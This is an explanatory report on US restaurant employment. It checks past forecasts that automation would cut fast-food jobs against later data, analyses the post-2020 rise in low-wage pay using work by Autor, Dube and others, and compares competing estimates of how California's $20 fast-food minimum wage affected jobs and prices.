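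A later report also made a forecast by Greg Creed, chief executive of Yum Brands, sound bolder than it was. In 2022 Deseret News reported that an executive at Yum, which owns KFC, Taco Bell and Pizza Hut, had predicted in 2017 that robots and AI could replace human workers by the mid-2020s. Creed had told CNBC, "I'm not sure we're going to have, you know, robots replacing people soon." But he thought Treasury secretary Steven Mnuchin was far off in claiming that AI was 50 to 100 years from affecting jobs. Creed expected "a dramatic change" in how far machines run the world, probably by the mid to late 2020s (Business Insider's *YUM CEO* has the fuller quotation).

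Creed gave no number of jobs and wasn't talking specifically about restaurant crews. As a remark about AI in general, his comment has held up much better than Mnuchin's.

One forecast from the period did include both a number and a date. Some writers suggested that fast-food employment could fall by 25 to 50 percent by around 2030, prompted by machines like one that a San Francisco startup showed in 2012. That machine supposedly made 350 complete hamburgers an hour and would pay for itself within a year.

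Sceptics at the time included Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, who told Reuters in 2016, "It's not like we're at the precipice of a revolution." The National Restaurant Association counted slightly more workers per restaurant in 2015 than in 2001, although it opposed higher minimum wages and might have preferred a figure that showed job losses. Restaurant operators said digital ordering had moved work from the counter to the kitchen and to delivery without eliminating jobs.

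### A labour surplus that didn't come

The pandemic led to a different kind of forecast, that these jobs would disappear because the customers had gone. Autor and Reynolds made this forecast in *The Nature of Work after the COVID Crisis* (July 2020). Both had worked on MIT's task force on the future of work. In the autumn of 2019 they had expected rich countries to have more job openings than workers for the next two decades, but less than a year later they no longer trusted that forecast.

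Autor and Reynolds predicted steep declines in demand for cleaners, security guards, hotel and restaurant staff and drivers, mainly because of remote work. These occupations belonged to a group that accounted for one in four American jobs. Employers expected the share of working days done at home to be three times as high after the pandemic as before it. People working from home don't buy lunch near the office, and companies that meet by video don't need flights, taxis or hotel rooms. Autor and Reynolds also expected cities to become less attractive, and thought low-paid workers would find it expensive to follow jobs out of them. They expected small firms to fail more often than large ones, which pass on a smaller share of their earnings to workers.

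Autor and Reynolds didn't think an economy gains from losing its worst jobs, because losing a restaurant job does nothing to create a better one elsewhere. They thought people who kept these jobs might end up with even lower wages.

Autor and Reynolds also expected what they called "automation forcing". Lockdowns and distancing rules had left employers temporarily short of workers, and employers had found ways to manage with fewer people per store. Autor and Reynolds expected employers to retain some of these methods afterwards, and predicted leaner staffing in restaurants, shops, car dealerships and meat-packing plants. They gave no percentages or dates.

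Then they raised an objection to their own argument. If millions of people were looking for work, labour would be cheap and employers would have less reason to buy machines, which might slow automation for a while. The labour-saving methods would still be "waiting in the wings" once the labour market tightened.

They allowed for a best case in which the economy quickly returned to the tight labour markets of the late 2010s, but wrote that "certainly their return is some years off". They were wrong. By early 2022 the employment rate of adults with only a high-school education was back at its early-2020 level, according to Chicago Booth's *Can labor markets save capitalism*, a podcast discussing one of Autor's later papers. Restaurants were raising pay fast to fill shifts.

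In another podcast, McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on pandemic paradoxes, labor market myths, and 'cowboy capitalism'*, Autor himself said he had expected more jobseekers than job openings, but "in fact, we're in the opposite situation". Government payments had given households a lot of money to spend, while more than a million people had left the labour force, for reasons he said nobody fully understood. The shortage of workers that he and Reynolds had predicted in 2019, and then stopped expecting, had come earlier than they first forecast.

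Other forecasters expected the pandemic itself to lead firms to automate. International Monetary Fund economists found that earlier pandemics had encouraged firms to invest in machines, and wrote in January 2021 that worries about robots "seem justified". In a World Economic Forum survey, 43 percent of companies planned to reduce their workforce because of new technology. Both findings appear in Slashdot's *Automation Is Now Taking Service Jobs Once Thought Safe*, which reposts an Associated Press story. Neither includes an estimate of how many restaurant jobs would be lost.

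Because the recovery was fast, there was no chance to see whether cheap labour would have held automation back. The recovery created the tight labour market in which Autor and Reynolds expected the new methods to spread. Some did, especially ordering by screen and phone, but kitchens were harder to automate. In 2022 Chris Kempczinski, chief executive of McDonald's, said that the company had spent a lot of time and money on automation and that "there is not going to be a silver bullet". He said most restaurants lacked the floor space and would need new utilities and ventilation.

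### Restaurant and delivery jobs since 2019

By early 2026, fast-food and fast-casual restaurants had about 79,000 more jobs than before the pandemic, a rise of 2 percent, according to National Restaurant Association figures that Rogelberg reports. Full-service restaurants still had 210,000 fewer jobs than before the pandemic, a drop of 3.7 percent. Together, the two groups were down by about 131,000 jobs.

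Official figures for the workers themselves are less cheerful about fast food:

| | 2019 or just before the pandemic | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-food and fast-casual restaurant jobs | – | early 2026 | +2 percent |
| Full-service restaurant jobs | – | early 2026 | −3.7 percent |
| Fast-food and counter workers | 4,047,700 | 3,854,050 (May 2025) | −4.8 percent |
| All US jobs | 162.8 million | 170.0 million (2024) | +4.4 percent |

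The first and third rows are compatible because fast-food restaurants also employ cooks and managers, and many counter workers have jobs in cafeterias and hospitals. The 2019 count of workers also comes from a different Bureau series than the 2025 count. The 2019 series includes the self-employed, and the Bureau was revising its occupational categories at the time. These differences could partly explain a gap of a few percent. It seems safe to say that fast-food employment is within about 5 percent of its 2019 level, while total employment in the economy has grown by more than 4 percent.

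That is far from the 25 to 50 percent cut. Even a 25 percent cut from the 2019 level would leave about 3.0 million fast-food and counter workers in 2030. To reach that number, employment would have to fall by more than 800,000 from its May 2025 level in about five years.

Autor and Reynolds's forecast was more accurate for full-service restaurants than for fast food. The shortfall of 210,000 full-service jobs is consistent with their account of empty offices and cancelled business trips, although higher menu prices or a switch to takeout could also have caused it.

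Before-and-after comparisons for delivery are much weaker. Employers still had 983,300 light truck drivers in May 2025, twelve years after Frey and Osborne labelled the job fully automatable. But payroll counts exclude app couriers who work as contractors, so they miss much of what has changed.

Forecasters were right that customers would order from screens. Autor and Reynolds were also right to expect leaner staffing, and restaurants now sell more per worker. But most forecasters underestimated how much other work there was for the staff to do. Frey and Osborne did list as a limitation that their probabilities didn't account for machines taking over one task and freeing workers for others.

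### Official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects the number of jobs in each occupation every year. Its economists project demand for what each industry sells, which usually rises with population, and estimate how many workers of each type the industry will need, given past trends and the new technology they expect. The projections therefore account for changes in demand and other factors as well as automation, while Frey and Osborne looked only at the work machines might take over, using the mix of jobs that existed in 2010.

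The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections have not been especially accurate for fast food. The Bureau projected that the number of fast-food and counter workers would grow by 13.7 percent between 2008 and 2018, but it grew by 29.7 percent. Frey and Osborne had criticised the Bureau for lagging behind technology, which would normally make its job forecasts too high, but this one was far too low. For 2019 to 2029, the Bureau projected growth of another 11.4 percent, to 4.5 million. That forecast looks too high, since employers would have to add about 650,000 of these workers between May 2025 and 2029 to reach it. The apparent shortfall is more surprising because total employment has already passed the level projected for 2029. It reached 170.0 million in 2024, according to the Bureau's *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), compared with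 the 168.8 million earlier projected for 2029.

During the pandemic, the Bureau of Labor Statistics also published alternative scenarios in *Projected percent change in employment, by selected food and drink services occupations*. Its ordinary projection was that the number of waiters would grow by 3.7 percent between 2019 and 2029. The number would fall by 5.6 percent if the pandemic had a moderate lasting effect, and by 12.9 percent if it had a strong one. Full-service restaurants' 3.7 percent employment shortfall in early 2026 is between the ordinary projection and the moderate scenario, though it covers cooks and managers as well as waiters.

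The Bureau's forecasts have missed by a lot, but they start from how occupations usually behave, and large occupations seldom shrink quickly. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 percent of occupations shrank by a quarter or more per decade, and most of those were small. Among occupations that began with more than 250,000 jobs, those shrinking that fast held less than 5 percent of the jobs. A machine that could make hamburgers was not enough evidence to predict in 2012 that fast food would lose a quarter to half of its workers by 2030, because a loss that large would have been very unusual.

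## Why did restaurant pay rise so fast after 2020, and has the gain lasted?

American restaurants and bars cut about 5.5 million jobs in April 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A year later they were trying to hire at the same time, and many couldn't fill their shifts at the old wage. Low-paid workers' wages rose quickly for about two years. Wage growth has since slowed, and how much of the gain those workers have kept depends partly on how you measure it.

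### Vacancies, quits and pay

Job openings in leisure and hospitality, which covers restaurants, hotels and entertainment, peaked in July 2021, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. Quits kept rising into the autumn. Fortune (2022) reported that 6.9 percent of workers in accommodation and food services quit in November 2021, compared with 1.7 percent in finance. The restaurant and hotel rate had risen 2.3 percentage points in a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2022). By August 2026 it had fallen to about half its November 2021 level, according to the Bureau's *Quits levels and rates by industry and region*.

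| Month | Quits rate in accommodation and food services | Quits a year at that rate, with 20 staff |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 4.6 percent | 11 |
| November 2021 | 6.9 percent | 17 |
| August 2025 | 3.9 percent | 9 |
| August 2026 | 3.5 percent | 8 |

The 2020 and 2021 rates are as first published, and the Bureau revises its figures later. Single months are also noisy. In this industry, a month-to-month change must reach 0.7 points to be statistically significant (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The fall since 2021 is far larger than that, but the difference between August 2025 and August 2026 could be mostly noise.

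Restaurant and hotel vacancies have fallen too, from 840,000 in July 2025 to 673,000 a year later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Their openings rate (vacancies as a share of all filled and unfilled jobs) fell from 5.6 to 4.5 percent, close to the 4.4 percent for the whole economy. The national rate peaked at 7.5 percent in March 2022, fell to 4.0 percent in December 2025 and was back at 4.6 percent in October 2026, according to Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026). Finance and professional services led the October openings.

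Average hourly pay in leisure and hospitality, including managers' pay, rose 19 percent in four years, from $19.76 in March 2022 (YCharts, *US Leisure and Hospitality Average Hourly Earnings*) to $23.57 in March 2026 (FRED, *Average Hourly Earnings of All Employees, Leisure and Hospitality*, 2026). Most of that rise only kept up with inflation. Real pay for nonsupervisory workers in accommodation and food services rose only about 4 percent over the same period (YCharts, *US Leisure and Hospitality, Accommodation and Food Services Real Average Hourly Earnings*, 2026).

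Autor and colleagues sorted occupations into three groups by their 2019 pay. Between early 2020 and mid-2023, average pay in the lowest group, which includes food preparation and cleaning, rose ten percentage points more than in the highest group. Most of the narrowing between low and high wages, which economists call wage compression, had happened by June 2022.

### Why workers were scarce

Between January and May 2020, the share of working-age adults with a job fell from 60.3 to 50.0 percent among those with no more than a high-school education, and from 84.3 to 77.4 percent among college graduates. By mid-2022, employment in the less-educated group had fully recovered, but employers were still short of staff. Throughout 2022 there were 0.5 to 0.6 unemployed people for each vacancy, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. People staying at home therefore explains the rise in pay better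 for 2021 than for 2022.

Illness kept some workers away. Goda and Soltas (2022), cited by Autor and colleagues, estimated that COVID-19 illness had removed about 500,000 people from the labour force, or roughly 0.3 percent of it. Restaurant work had also become less pleasant, with a risk of infection, fewer people on each shift and angrier customers, so part of the higher pay may have compensated workers for a worse job.

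School closures made it harder for parents to work, but Jason Furman, Melissa Kearney and Wilson Powell found in 2021 that mothers of young children accounted for very little of the missing employment, because employment had also fallen sharply among people without young children.

Many restaurant owners blamed unemployment benefits, which the federal government had topped up by $300 a week. In June 2021, 22 states ended all the extra federal benefits, about three months before they were due to expire. Coombs and colleagues used bank records to compare unemployed people in those states with similar people in states that kept paying. By early August, the share receiving benefits had fallen 35 percentage points more in the states that stopped, but the share with a job had risen only 4.4 points more, or about one person finding work for every eight who lost benefits. The extra money kept some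 people out of work, but ending it filled few vacancies.

Savings are harder to rule out as a cause. Relief payments helped raise the real incomes of the lowest-earning fifth of workers by more than 60 percent in 2020, according to research that Autor and colleagues cite. A cook with a few thousand dollars in the bank can turn down the first job offer and wait for one that pays more. Autor and colleagues find this explanation plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

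Probably few fast-food workers retired, because crews are young. Workers under 40 with no more than a high-school education make up 36 percent of the leisure and hospitality workforce, compared with 21 percent of all workers. But retirements from warehouses and shops could have opened up jobs that restaurant workers then took.

Lower immigration is a more plausible explanation. It reduces the number of workers without necessarily changing the share of adults who have jobs, so the recovery in that share by mid-2022 doesn't rule it out. Giovanni Peri and Reem Zaiour estimated that at the end of 2021 the country had about two million fewer working-age immigrants than if earlier trends had continued. Restaurants rely heavily on immigrants, especially in kitchens, so the shortfall would have affected them more than most employers.

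The past two years show that a smaller supply of workers isn't enough to cause a shortage. The Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* lists mass deportations among the policies that weakened the labour market that year. Fast Casual's *Restaurant summer hiring soft again, projected to add 450K jobs* (2026) puts the number of 16- to 19-year-olds in the workforce at about 6 million in April 2026, 200,000 fewer than in April of either 2024 or 2025. Yet restaurant vacancies fell by a fifth in the year to July 2026, because restaurants wanted fewer new staff. In 2021 customers were returning faster than employers could hire, so the missing immigrants could have mattered much more.

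The remaining explanation is that restaurant workers could get better jobs. The share of young hospitality workers without a college education who left for another industry each month rose from 1.49 percent before the pandemic to 1.73 percent in 2021–23, while arrivals from other industries hardly increased. Autor and colleagues focus mostly on this explanation, which has the best evidence.

### How competition for staff raised low wages

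In a textbook competitive market, a labor shortage raises pay for everyone with the same skills, including people who stay in their jobs. In the wage-posting model described earlier, a shortage mainly draws workers away from low-paying employers. If that model is right, workers should become more likely to leave over pay, and most of the gains should go to people who change jobs.

Autor and colleagues looked for this pattern in the Current Population Survey from January 2015 to June 2023. Participants give interviews for four months, stop for eight, and resume for another four. They report their wages twice, a year apart, and in most of the other interviews they say whether they still work for the same company. The researchers used inflation-adjusted hourly wages for employees aged 16 to 64. They took more precise figures on unemployment and job moves from government records.

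They measured inequality with the 90/10 gap, which compares the wage at the 90th percentile (higher than the pay of 90 percent of workers) with the wage at the 10th. Economists usually express it in log points:

90/10 gap = 100 × ln(90th-percentile wage ÷ 10th-percentile wage)

If the two wages are $60 and $12, the ratio is 5 and the gap is 161 log points. If the gap closes by 8.6 log points, the ratio falls to 5 × e^(−0.086), or 4.59, which is about 8 percent lower. Small changes in log points are close to percent changes, but the difference grows with larger changes, so a rise of 28.6 log points is a rise of 33 percent. Log points are useful because equal rises and falls cancel out, whereas a 33 percent rise followed by a 33 percent fall leaves a wage lower than it started.

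According to the paper, the US pay gap widened by 28.6 log points between 1979 and 2019, then narrowed by 8.6 between 2019 and mid-2023, reversing about 30 percent of the earlier increase. Most of the narrowing came from higher pay at the bottom, with real pay at the 10th percentile rising by 7.8 percent between January 2020 and June 2023.

When employers laid off millions of low-paid people in the spring of 2020, measured wages jumped because the people who kept their jobs were higher paid on average. The pay gap narrowed slightly more when Autor and colleagues held the make-up of the workforce constant, so the compression didn't come from this change in who was working.

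Minimum wages don't explain the fast rise in pay either. In 2015–19, the gap between low wages and the median narrowed only in the 29 states, plus Washington, DC, that set minimums above the federal level. After 2020 it also narrowed in the other 21 states, by slightly more. Before the pandemic, a 10 percent larger rise in a state's minimum wage was associated with about a 4 percent larger rise in wages at the 10th percentile. In 2020–23, the figure was only about 1 percent.

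#### Tight and slack states

If competition for workers raised low wages, they should have risen most where workers were hardest to find. Autor and colleagues scored each state on tightness, giving equal weight to low unemployment and to the rate at which people moved straight from one job to another. Idaho and North Dakota were tight, while California, New York and Massachusetts, which kept pandemic restrictions for longer, were relatively slack. They then estimated, for each state and half-year:

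wage growth = β × tightness in the previous half-year + state average + national average for that half-year + other adjustments

The two averages remove nationwide shocks and lasting differences between states, so the estimates show whether a state's wages grew unusually fast after its labour market became unusually tight. In 2021–23, an extra standard deviation of tightness went with about 5 percentage points more annual wage growth for the lowest-paid quarter of workers. For everyone else, the estimate was about 2 points and wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

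Prices also rose faster in states with tighter labor markets, by about 1.6 percentage points a year for the same difference in tightness, but low-paid workers there still kept most of the extra pay after inflation. Either more jobs or fewer workers could tighten a state's labor market. The comparison can't fully separate the two, but it does connect the raises to local competition for workers.

#### Were workers quicker to leave bad jobs?

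The evidence here is weaker. Among workers under 40 with no more than a high-school education, 10 percent higher pay was associated with about 3 percent fewer moves to another employer in 2015–19 and about 5.5 percent fewer in 2021–23 (separation elasticities of −0.32 and −0.55). But the samples were small, and there was about a 29 percent chance of seeing a difference at least that large if nothing had changed.

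The result is firmer in industries that pay unusually little for a given age and education. For the same young workers in those industries, the elasticity went from −0.64 to −1.23, a change significant at the 10 percent level. Autor and colleagues found no such increase among older workers without college or among graduates. This pattern matches the theory's prediction, though one result at the 10 percent level isn't strong proof.

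All these elasticities are closer to zero than the −2 used for the example restaurant's raise. They count only moves from one job to another, and household surveys can't show whether a worker earns little because the employer pays badly or because the worker has fewer skills. Mixing the two pulls the estimates towards zero, so they are better evidence of a change over time than of how many workers a raise would keep.

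#### The gains went to people who moved

The chance that a young worker without college would change employers in a given year rose from about 27 to 30 percent. Moving also paid better than before. Compared with 2015–19, these workers' annual wage growth improved by 1.31 log points relative to everyone else's:

| Source of the relative improvement | Log points a year |
|---|---|
| Larger gains for people who changed jobs | +1.32 |
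| More frequent job changes | +0.12 |
| Wage growth for people who stayed | −0.13 |
| Total | +1.31 |

Workers who stayed in their jobs got raises, but on the whole those raises did not keep up with inflation. A cook who worked at the same burger restaurant from 2021 to 2023 therefore probably gained much less from the labor shortage than one who left for a better-paying kitchen or a warehouse.

The split between movers and stayers is partly an estimate. The survey doesn't record job changes during its eight-month break, so Autor and colleagues calculated the yearly rate from the three months they could observe, assuming people moved equally often the rest of the year. The result is lopsided enough that only a large error would overturn it.

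### How a wage gain can last while wage growth lags

Dube's *The Wage Compression that Persisted* extends the wage figures to November 2025. By then, low-paid workers had kept most of their relative gain, and adjusting for age, education and gender made the gain look larger. But real pay at the 10th percentile had barely grown during 2025.

The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, reports the same combination. Its figures for real hourly wages, rescaled so that 2019 equals 100, look like this:

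| Year | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2021 | 107.2 | 104.2 | 103.7 |
| 2023 | 112.4 | 104.5 | 105.2 |
| 2024 | 115.4 | 105.8 | 107.0 |
| 2025 | 115.0 | 106.6 | 107.4 |

In 2025 the 10th-percentile wage fell by 0.3 percent, to $14.56, while the median rose by 0.8 percent. Relative to the median, the 10th-percentile wage was still about 8 percent higher than in 2019. At the 2025 pace, that gain would take about seven years to disappear. Reports that wages are now growing more slowly for low-paid workers than for the average worker are therefore compatible with Dube's finding.

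*Rising Inequality at the Bottom* (O'Trakoun, 2026) reports that weekly earnings for the bottom tenth of earners have grown more slowly than the median since 2023. The gap between the two has widened, though it is still smaller than its average from 2000 to 2019. The ratio between the top and bottom tenths has stayed roughly flat because growth at the top has slowed too.

O'Trakoun dates the reversal two years earlier than it appears in the table above. One likely reason is that the weekly series covers only full-time workers, which excludes most fast-food crews, while the Economic Policy Institute's hourly figures include part-timers.

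According to the Cleveland Fed's *Dollars and Cents*, real pay at the 10th percentile rose by 9.7 percent between early 2020 and the third quarter of 2025, more than twice the 4.5 percent rise at the 90th. In dollars, the gain was $1.34 an hour at the 10th percentile and $3.09 at the 90th. But by the end of that period, pay at the 10th percentile had slipped below where it would have been if its 2015–19 growth had continued. That earlier trend is a demanding comparison, since state minimum wages had been pushing it up.

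#### A change in the survey

One apparent sign that inequality has rebounded comes from a change in how the Census Bureau records high pay. To protect privacy, the bureau used to record any weekly pay above $2,884.61 as exactly that amount. In April 2023 it began replacing the pay of the top 3 percent with their average, which has been about $9,300 a week. The change made measured average pay in the top quarter jump, with annual growth reaching about 17 percent in late 2024. The Chicago Fed's *Topcoding and Measuring Wage Growth* (2026) shows that most of this jump disappears when you use the median wage within the top quarter.

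The 90th percentile is also fairly reliable because it was just below the old cap in 2022, when about 7.5 percent of workers earned the cap or more. Autor and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping people who joined the survey after 2022.

Wage growth for the lowest-paid workers still slowed after adjusting for inflation. By the Chicago Fed's measure, real wage growth for the lowest-paid quarter of workers turned negative in late 2024, before it did for any other pay group. Using a price index for lower-income households gives similar results.

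#### Restaurant pay in 2026

Figures for restaurants themselves conflict, but pay in the broader leisure and hospitality sector has recently risen slightly faster than the private-sector average. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics payroll figures, nonsupervisory workers in leisure and hospitality earned $19.97 an hour in February 2025 and $20.85 a year later, a rise of 4.4 percent. Pay for nonsupervisory workers across the private sector rose 3.7 percent, from $30.89 to $32.03. Hospitality pay therefore went from 64.6 to 65.1 percent of the private-sector average.

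Indeed Hiring Lab, however, used the government's Employment Cost Index and found that accommodation and food services had the slowest annual wage growth of any industry in the second quarter of 2026, at 2.6 percent. Wages across the private sector grew 3.1 percent, 0.4 percentage points below inflation, so restaurant and hotel workers were probably losing purchasing power.

The two measures cover different periods, and only the Employment Cost Index follows a fixed mix of jobs. Average hourly pay rises if a chain cuts its lowest-paid shifts, even when nobody gets a raise, so the index is the better guide to whether employers are raising pay for the same work. Wages in Indeed's job advertisements tend to move about seven months ahead of the index. They grew by only 2.4 percent across all industries in the year to June 2026, so pay growth is likely to slow further.

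Dube expects the lowest-paid workers' gains to be the most vulnerable if unemployment rises and hiring slows. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4 percent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Low unemployment protects restaurant workers less than it did in 2022, because the recent growth in vacancies has been in finance and professional services, which few fast-food workers can easily enter. Restaurant owners also have much less reason to offer another raise, because staff are quitting half as often as in late 2021.

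## What did California's $20 fast-food wage do to jobs, prices, turnover and machines?

By 2024 most American restaurant owners were under less pressure to offer raises, but California law forced many owners there to do so. Assembly Bill 1228 (AB 1228) raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour on April 1, 2024. It covers chains with at least 60 locations nationwide, including franchisee-owned restaurants. The general $16 minimum still applied to independent and full-service restaurants.

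The law was a compromise in which the chains accepted the higher wage and a service workers' union gave up a proposal to make the chains jointly liable for how franchisees treat staff. The law also stops cities and counties from setting a higher minimum just for fast food before 2029, according to *California Enacts Fast Food Bill with $20 Minimum Wage*, a note by the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup.

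Estimates of the number of workers covered range from more than 500,000 in news reports to about 730,000 from the Office of the Governor of California (2026). Edgeworth Economics' *Nearly Half of Limited-Service Restaurants in California* identified 228 covered businesses with about 24,120 restaurants, or 49.5 percent of the state's limited-service restaurants. Figures for the whole sector therefore also include restaurants that didn't have to pay $20.

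### A big raise in a single state

The new minimum was about 77 percent of California's median hourly wage, while earlier state minimums had ranged from 42 to 62 percent of the median. Customers who disliked a chain's new prices could switch to an independent restaurant that still paid $16. California's fast-food chains are therefore a good test of whether a high minimum wage destroys many jobs or leads restaurants to install many machines.

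Dube (2026) estimates in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* that average fast-food pay rose about 7 percent, much less than the 25 percent increase in the minimum. Many workers already earned more than $16, because some cities had higher minimums and some chains paid more than required. In-N-Out, for example, was offering new staff $17.50 in 2023. The 7 percent figure also averages together employers that the law covered and those it didn't. Pay rose 10.4 to 11.8 percent at firms with 500 or more employees but only 1.1 to 2.4 percent at the smallest, according to *Labor market effects of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage*, Altiorem's summary of Dube's paper.

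Measuring the raise's effects is harder because it applied in only one state. Anything else that affected California restaurants after 2023 can look like an effect of the law. When many states raise their minimum wages in different years, a bad harvest or a tech slump in one of them tends to average out.

### How many jobs?

The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in other states from the change in California. If fast-food employment fell 2 percent in California and grew 1 percent elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a loss of 3 percent. This estimate is right only if, without the wage increase, employment in California would have changed at the same rate as in the other states.

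*Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* (Clemens, Edwards and Meer, 2025) compared fast-food employment in California with the rest of the country from September 2023, when the governor signed the law, to September 2024. It used the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, a nearly complete count of jobs from employers' filings. California's fast-food employment fell 2.7 percent relative to other states. Adjusting for earlier trends increased the loss to 3.2 percent. This adjustment assumes that California's faster growth, apparently about half a percentage point a year, would have continued. The estimated loss grew again after subtracting changes over the same period in industries with few minimum-wage workers. The median estimate was a loss of 18,000 jobs, out of a total that must have been around 560,000.

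The 2026 revision of *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) covers two years and adds a second dataset, the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. This dataset comes from workers' pay records, so it also shows who left an employer.

Dube used the same two datasets. The comparison group was 20 states where the federal minimum of $7.25 still applies to fast food, and the results were much closer to zero:

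| Estimate | Data | Change in fast-food jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Clemens and colleagues, after one year | Quarterly Census | −3 percent |
| Clemens and colleagues, after one year | Workforce Indicators | −1.5 percent |
| Clemens and colleagues, after two years | both | about −3.5 percent |
| Dube, ordinary difference-in-differences | Quarterly Census, to September 2025 | −1.4 percent |
| Dube, synthetic difference-in-differences | Quarterly Census, to September 2025 | −0.3 percent |
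| Dube, 16 versions | Workforce Indicators, to December 2024 | −0.6 to +1.7 percent |

On a base of 560,000, these estimates run from a loss of about 20,000 jobs to a gain of nearly 10,000.

Economists often divide the percentage change in jobs by the percentage change in pay to get the own-wage elasticity. A 1.4 percent loss of jobs after a raise of about 7.5 percent gives −0.19. Dube gets elasticities from −0.29 to +0.26 across 32 versions of the calculation. The median for 27 earlier state increases was −0.02, so California doesn't stand out even though its minimum was much higher relative to local pay. The two-year estimate from Clemens and colleagues implies an elasticity between −0.4 and −0.5 if pay rose by 7 or 8 percent.

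A third team, Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy at the University of California, Berkeley, used data from outside the government datasets. Their April 2026 paper used Glassdoor and Square for pay, mobile-phone locations for the number of workers entering restaurants, and DoorDash for menu prices, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Economists warned California not to raise the minimum wage to $20*. They found that covered workers' weekly pay rose 11 percent and employment didn't fall. The pay increase is close to Dube's figure for the largest employers, which is reassuring because the data are so different. Phone locations are a less reliable way to count jobs, since a phone that stays in a restaurant all afternoon could belong to a customer.

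### Where the disagreement comes from

Much of the gap between Dube's estimates and those of Clemens and colleagues comes from how they estimate what would have happened in California without the law. Synthetic difference-in-differences compares California with a weighted average of other states, with weights chosen so that the average followed California's path before the law. It also gives more weight to the pre-law quarters that are most useful for the comparison. It then measures how far California and the average moved apart after the law.

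According to Altiorem, Dube's stand-in for California is 61 percent Idaho, 22 percent Utah, 7 percent each Pennsylvania and Texas, and 4 percent Georgia. Using it instead of a plain average of the 20 states reduces the estimated loss from 1.4 to 0.3 percent. That suggests fast food in California was already growing more slowly than in the average comparison state, and that the larger estimate counted this older gap as an effect of the law. Clemens and colleagues' first paper also adjusted for earlier trends, but its estimated loss grew. Both adjustments are reasonable. Whether California was gaining or falling behind before the law depends on which states you compare it with and how many years you go back.

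Dube's method also has a weakness. Idaho and Utah make up more than four fifths of the stand-in for California. Their restaurants had tracked California's closely, but their economies are very different. Idaho had one of the tightest labour markets in the country in 2021–23, while California's was relatively slack. Anything unusual that happened to Idaho's fast-food restaurants in 2024 would distort the estimate for California.

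Clemens and colleagues discuss Dube's results in the revised paper and again in *We Just Created More Than 1,000 Synthetic Controls* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, October 2026). Building more than 1,000 stand-ins is a sensible response to this problem because it can show how much a result depends on the choice of states.

Dube attributes the Quarterly Census's worse employment figures, compared with the Workforce Indicators, to how it counts workers. The Quarterly Census counts everybody paid during the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. If a cook quits on the 8th and a replacement starts on the 10th, one position appears as two workers. When fewer people quit, this double counting shrinks, and employment seems to fall even if every position is still filled.

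The effect is real, but you can estimate roughly how large it could be. If the restaurant with 20 positions and 24 departures a year pays every two weeks and replaces people at once, an average pay period contains 0.92 departures, so the count is 20.92. A 12 to 22 percent fall in turnover, roughly what Dube found, would lower the count by 0.5 to 1 percent. That could account for much of Dube's own 1.4 percent, but for less than a third of a 3.5 percent loss. Dube's argument also doesn't explain why the revised estimates from Clemens and colleagues reach 3.5 percent in the Workforce Indicators too after two years.

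The Sling's *Was California's 2024 Minimum Wage Increase for Fast-Food Workers Bad Economic Policy?*, a critique of the first paper, objects to measuring from September 2023, half a year before the $20 wage took effect in April 2024. But employers knew the increase was coming, and two Pizza Hut franchise operators announced in December 2023 that they would dismiss their delivery drivers. Measuring from September includes early cuts like these, which measuring from April would miss, along with anything else that happened over the winter.

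Dube's Workforce Indicators end in December 2024, nine months after the raise, so they can't show losses that build up later. An ordinary difference-in-differences also usually averages over all the quarters after a law, so if jobs disappear gradually, it gives a smaller number than a measurement at the two-year mark. But later data also pick up more unrelated events. Reich told Rogelberg about a University of California, Merced study that found a 3.1 percent drop in California's private-sector employment after immigration raids increased. Fast-food restaurants could have lost both workers and customers because of the raids.

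The monthly payroll survey was a weak basis for claims on both sides. The International Franchise Association's *One Year Later, the Numbers Are Clear* (2025) used it to claim 22,717 lost jobs since the law was signed, without comparing California with anywhere else. Reich and Sosinskiy's earlier 2024 paper, which found no job losses, relied partly on preliminary payroll figures. In March 2025 the state revised its estimate for limited-service restaurants down by 21,500 jobs. According to Connect CRE, a white paper by Christopher Thornberg of Beacon Economics concluded that the early claims of success had been premature.

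A small loss of jobs looks more likely than none, mainly because the two-year estimates agree across datasets, but the true loss could well be 1 percent rather than 3.5 percent. Sector totals also dilute the effect on the chains the law covers, because they include restaurants it doesn't cover. *We've Got You Covered* (Melo, Neumark and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence on individual establishments, which makes it possible to separate the two groups.

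Even with the larger job loss, fast-food workers as a group would earn more. If pay rises 8 percent and employment falls 3.5 percent, total earnings rise by about 4 percent, provided hours per worker don't change. The Sling estimates the gain at $7,200 a year for each worker who kept a job, assuming everyone got the full $4-an-hour raise and works 1,800 hours a year. But average pay rose much less than $4, and American food-service employees work closer to 1,300 hours.

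### Who paid for the raise?

Rogelberg reports Reich's calculation of pass-through, the share of a cost increase that customers pay in higher prices. Labour is about 30 percent of a restaurant's operating costs, so an 11 percent rise in pay adds about 3 percent to costs. Prices rose about 1.5 percent, or six cents on a $4 item, so customers paid about half of the increase. Owners had to cover the rest through lower profits, lower turnover or more output per worker.

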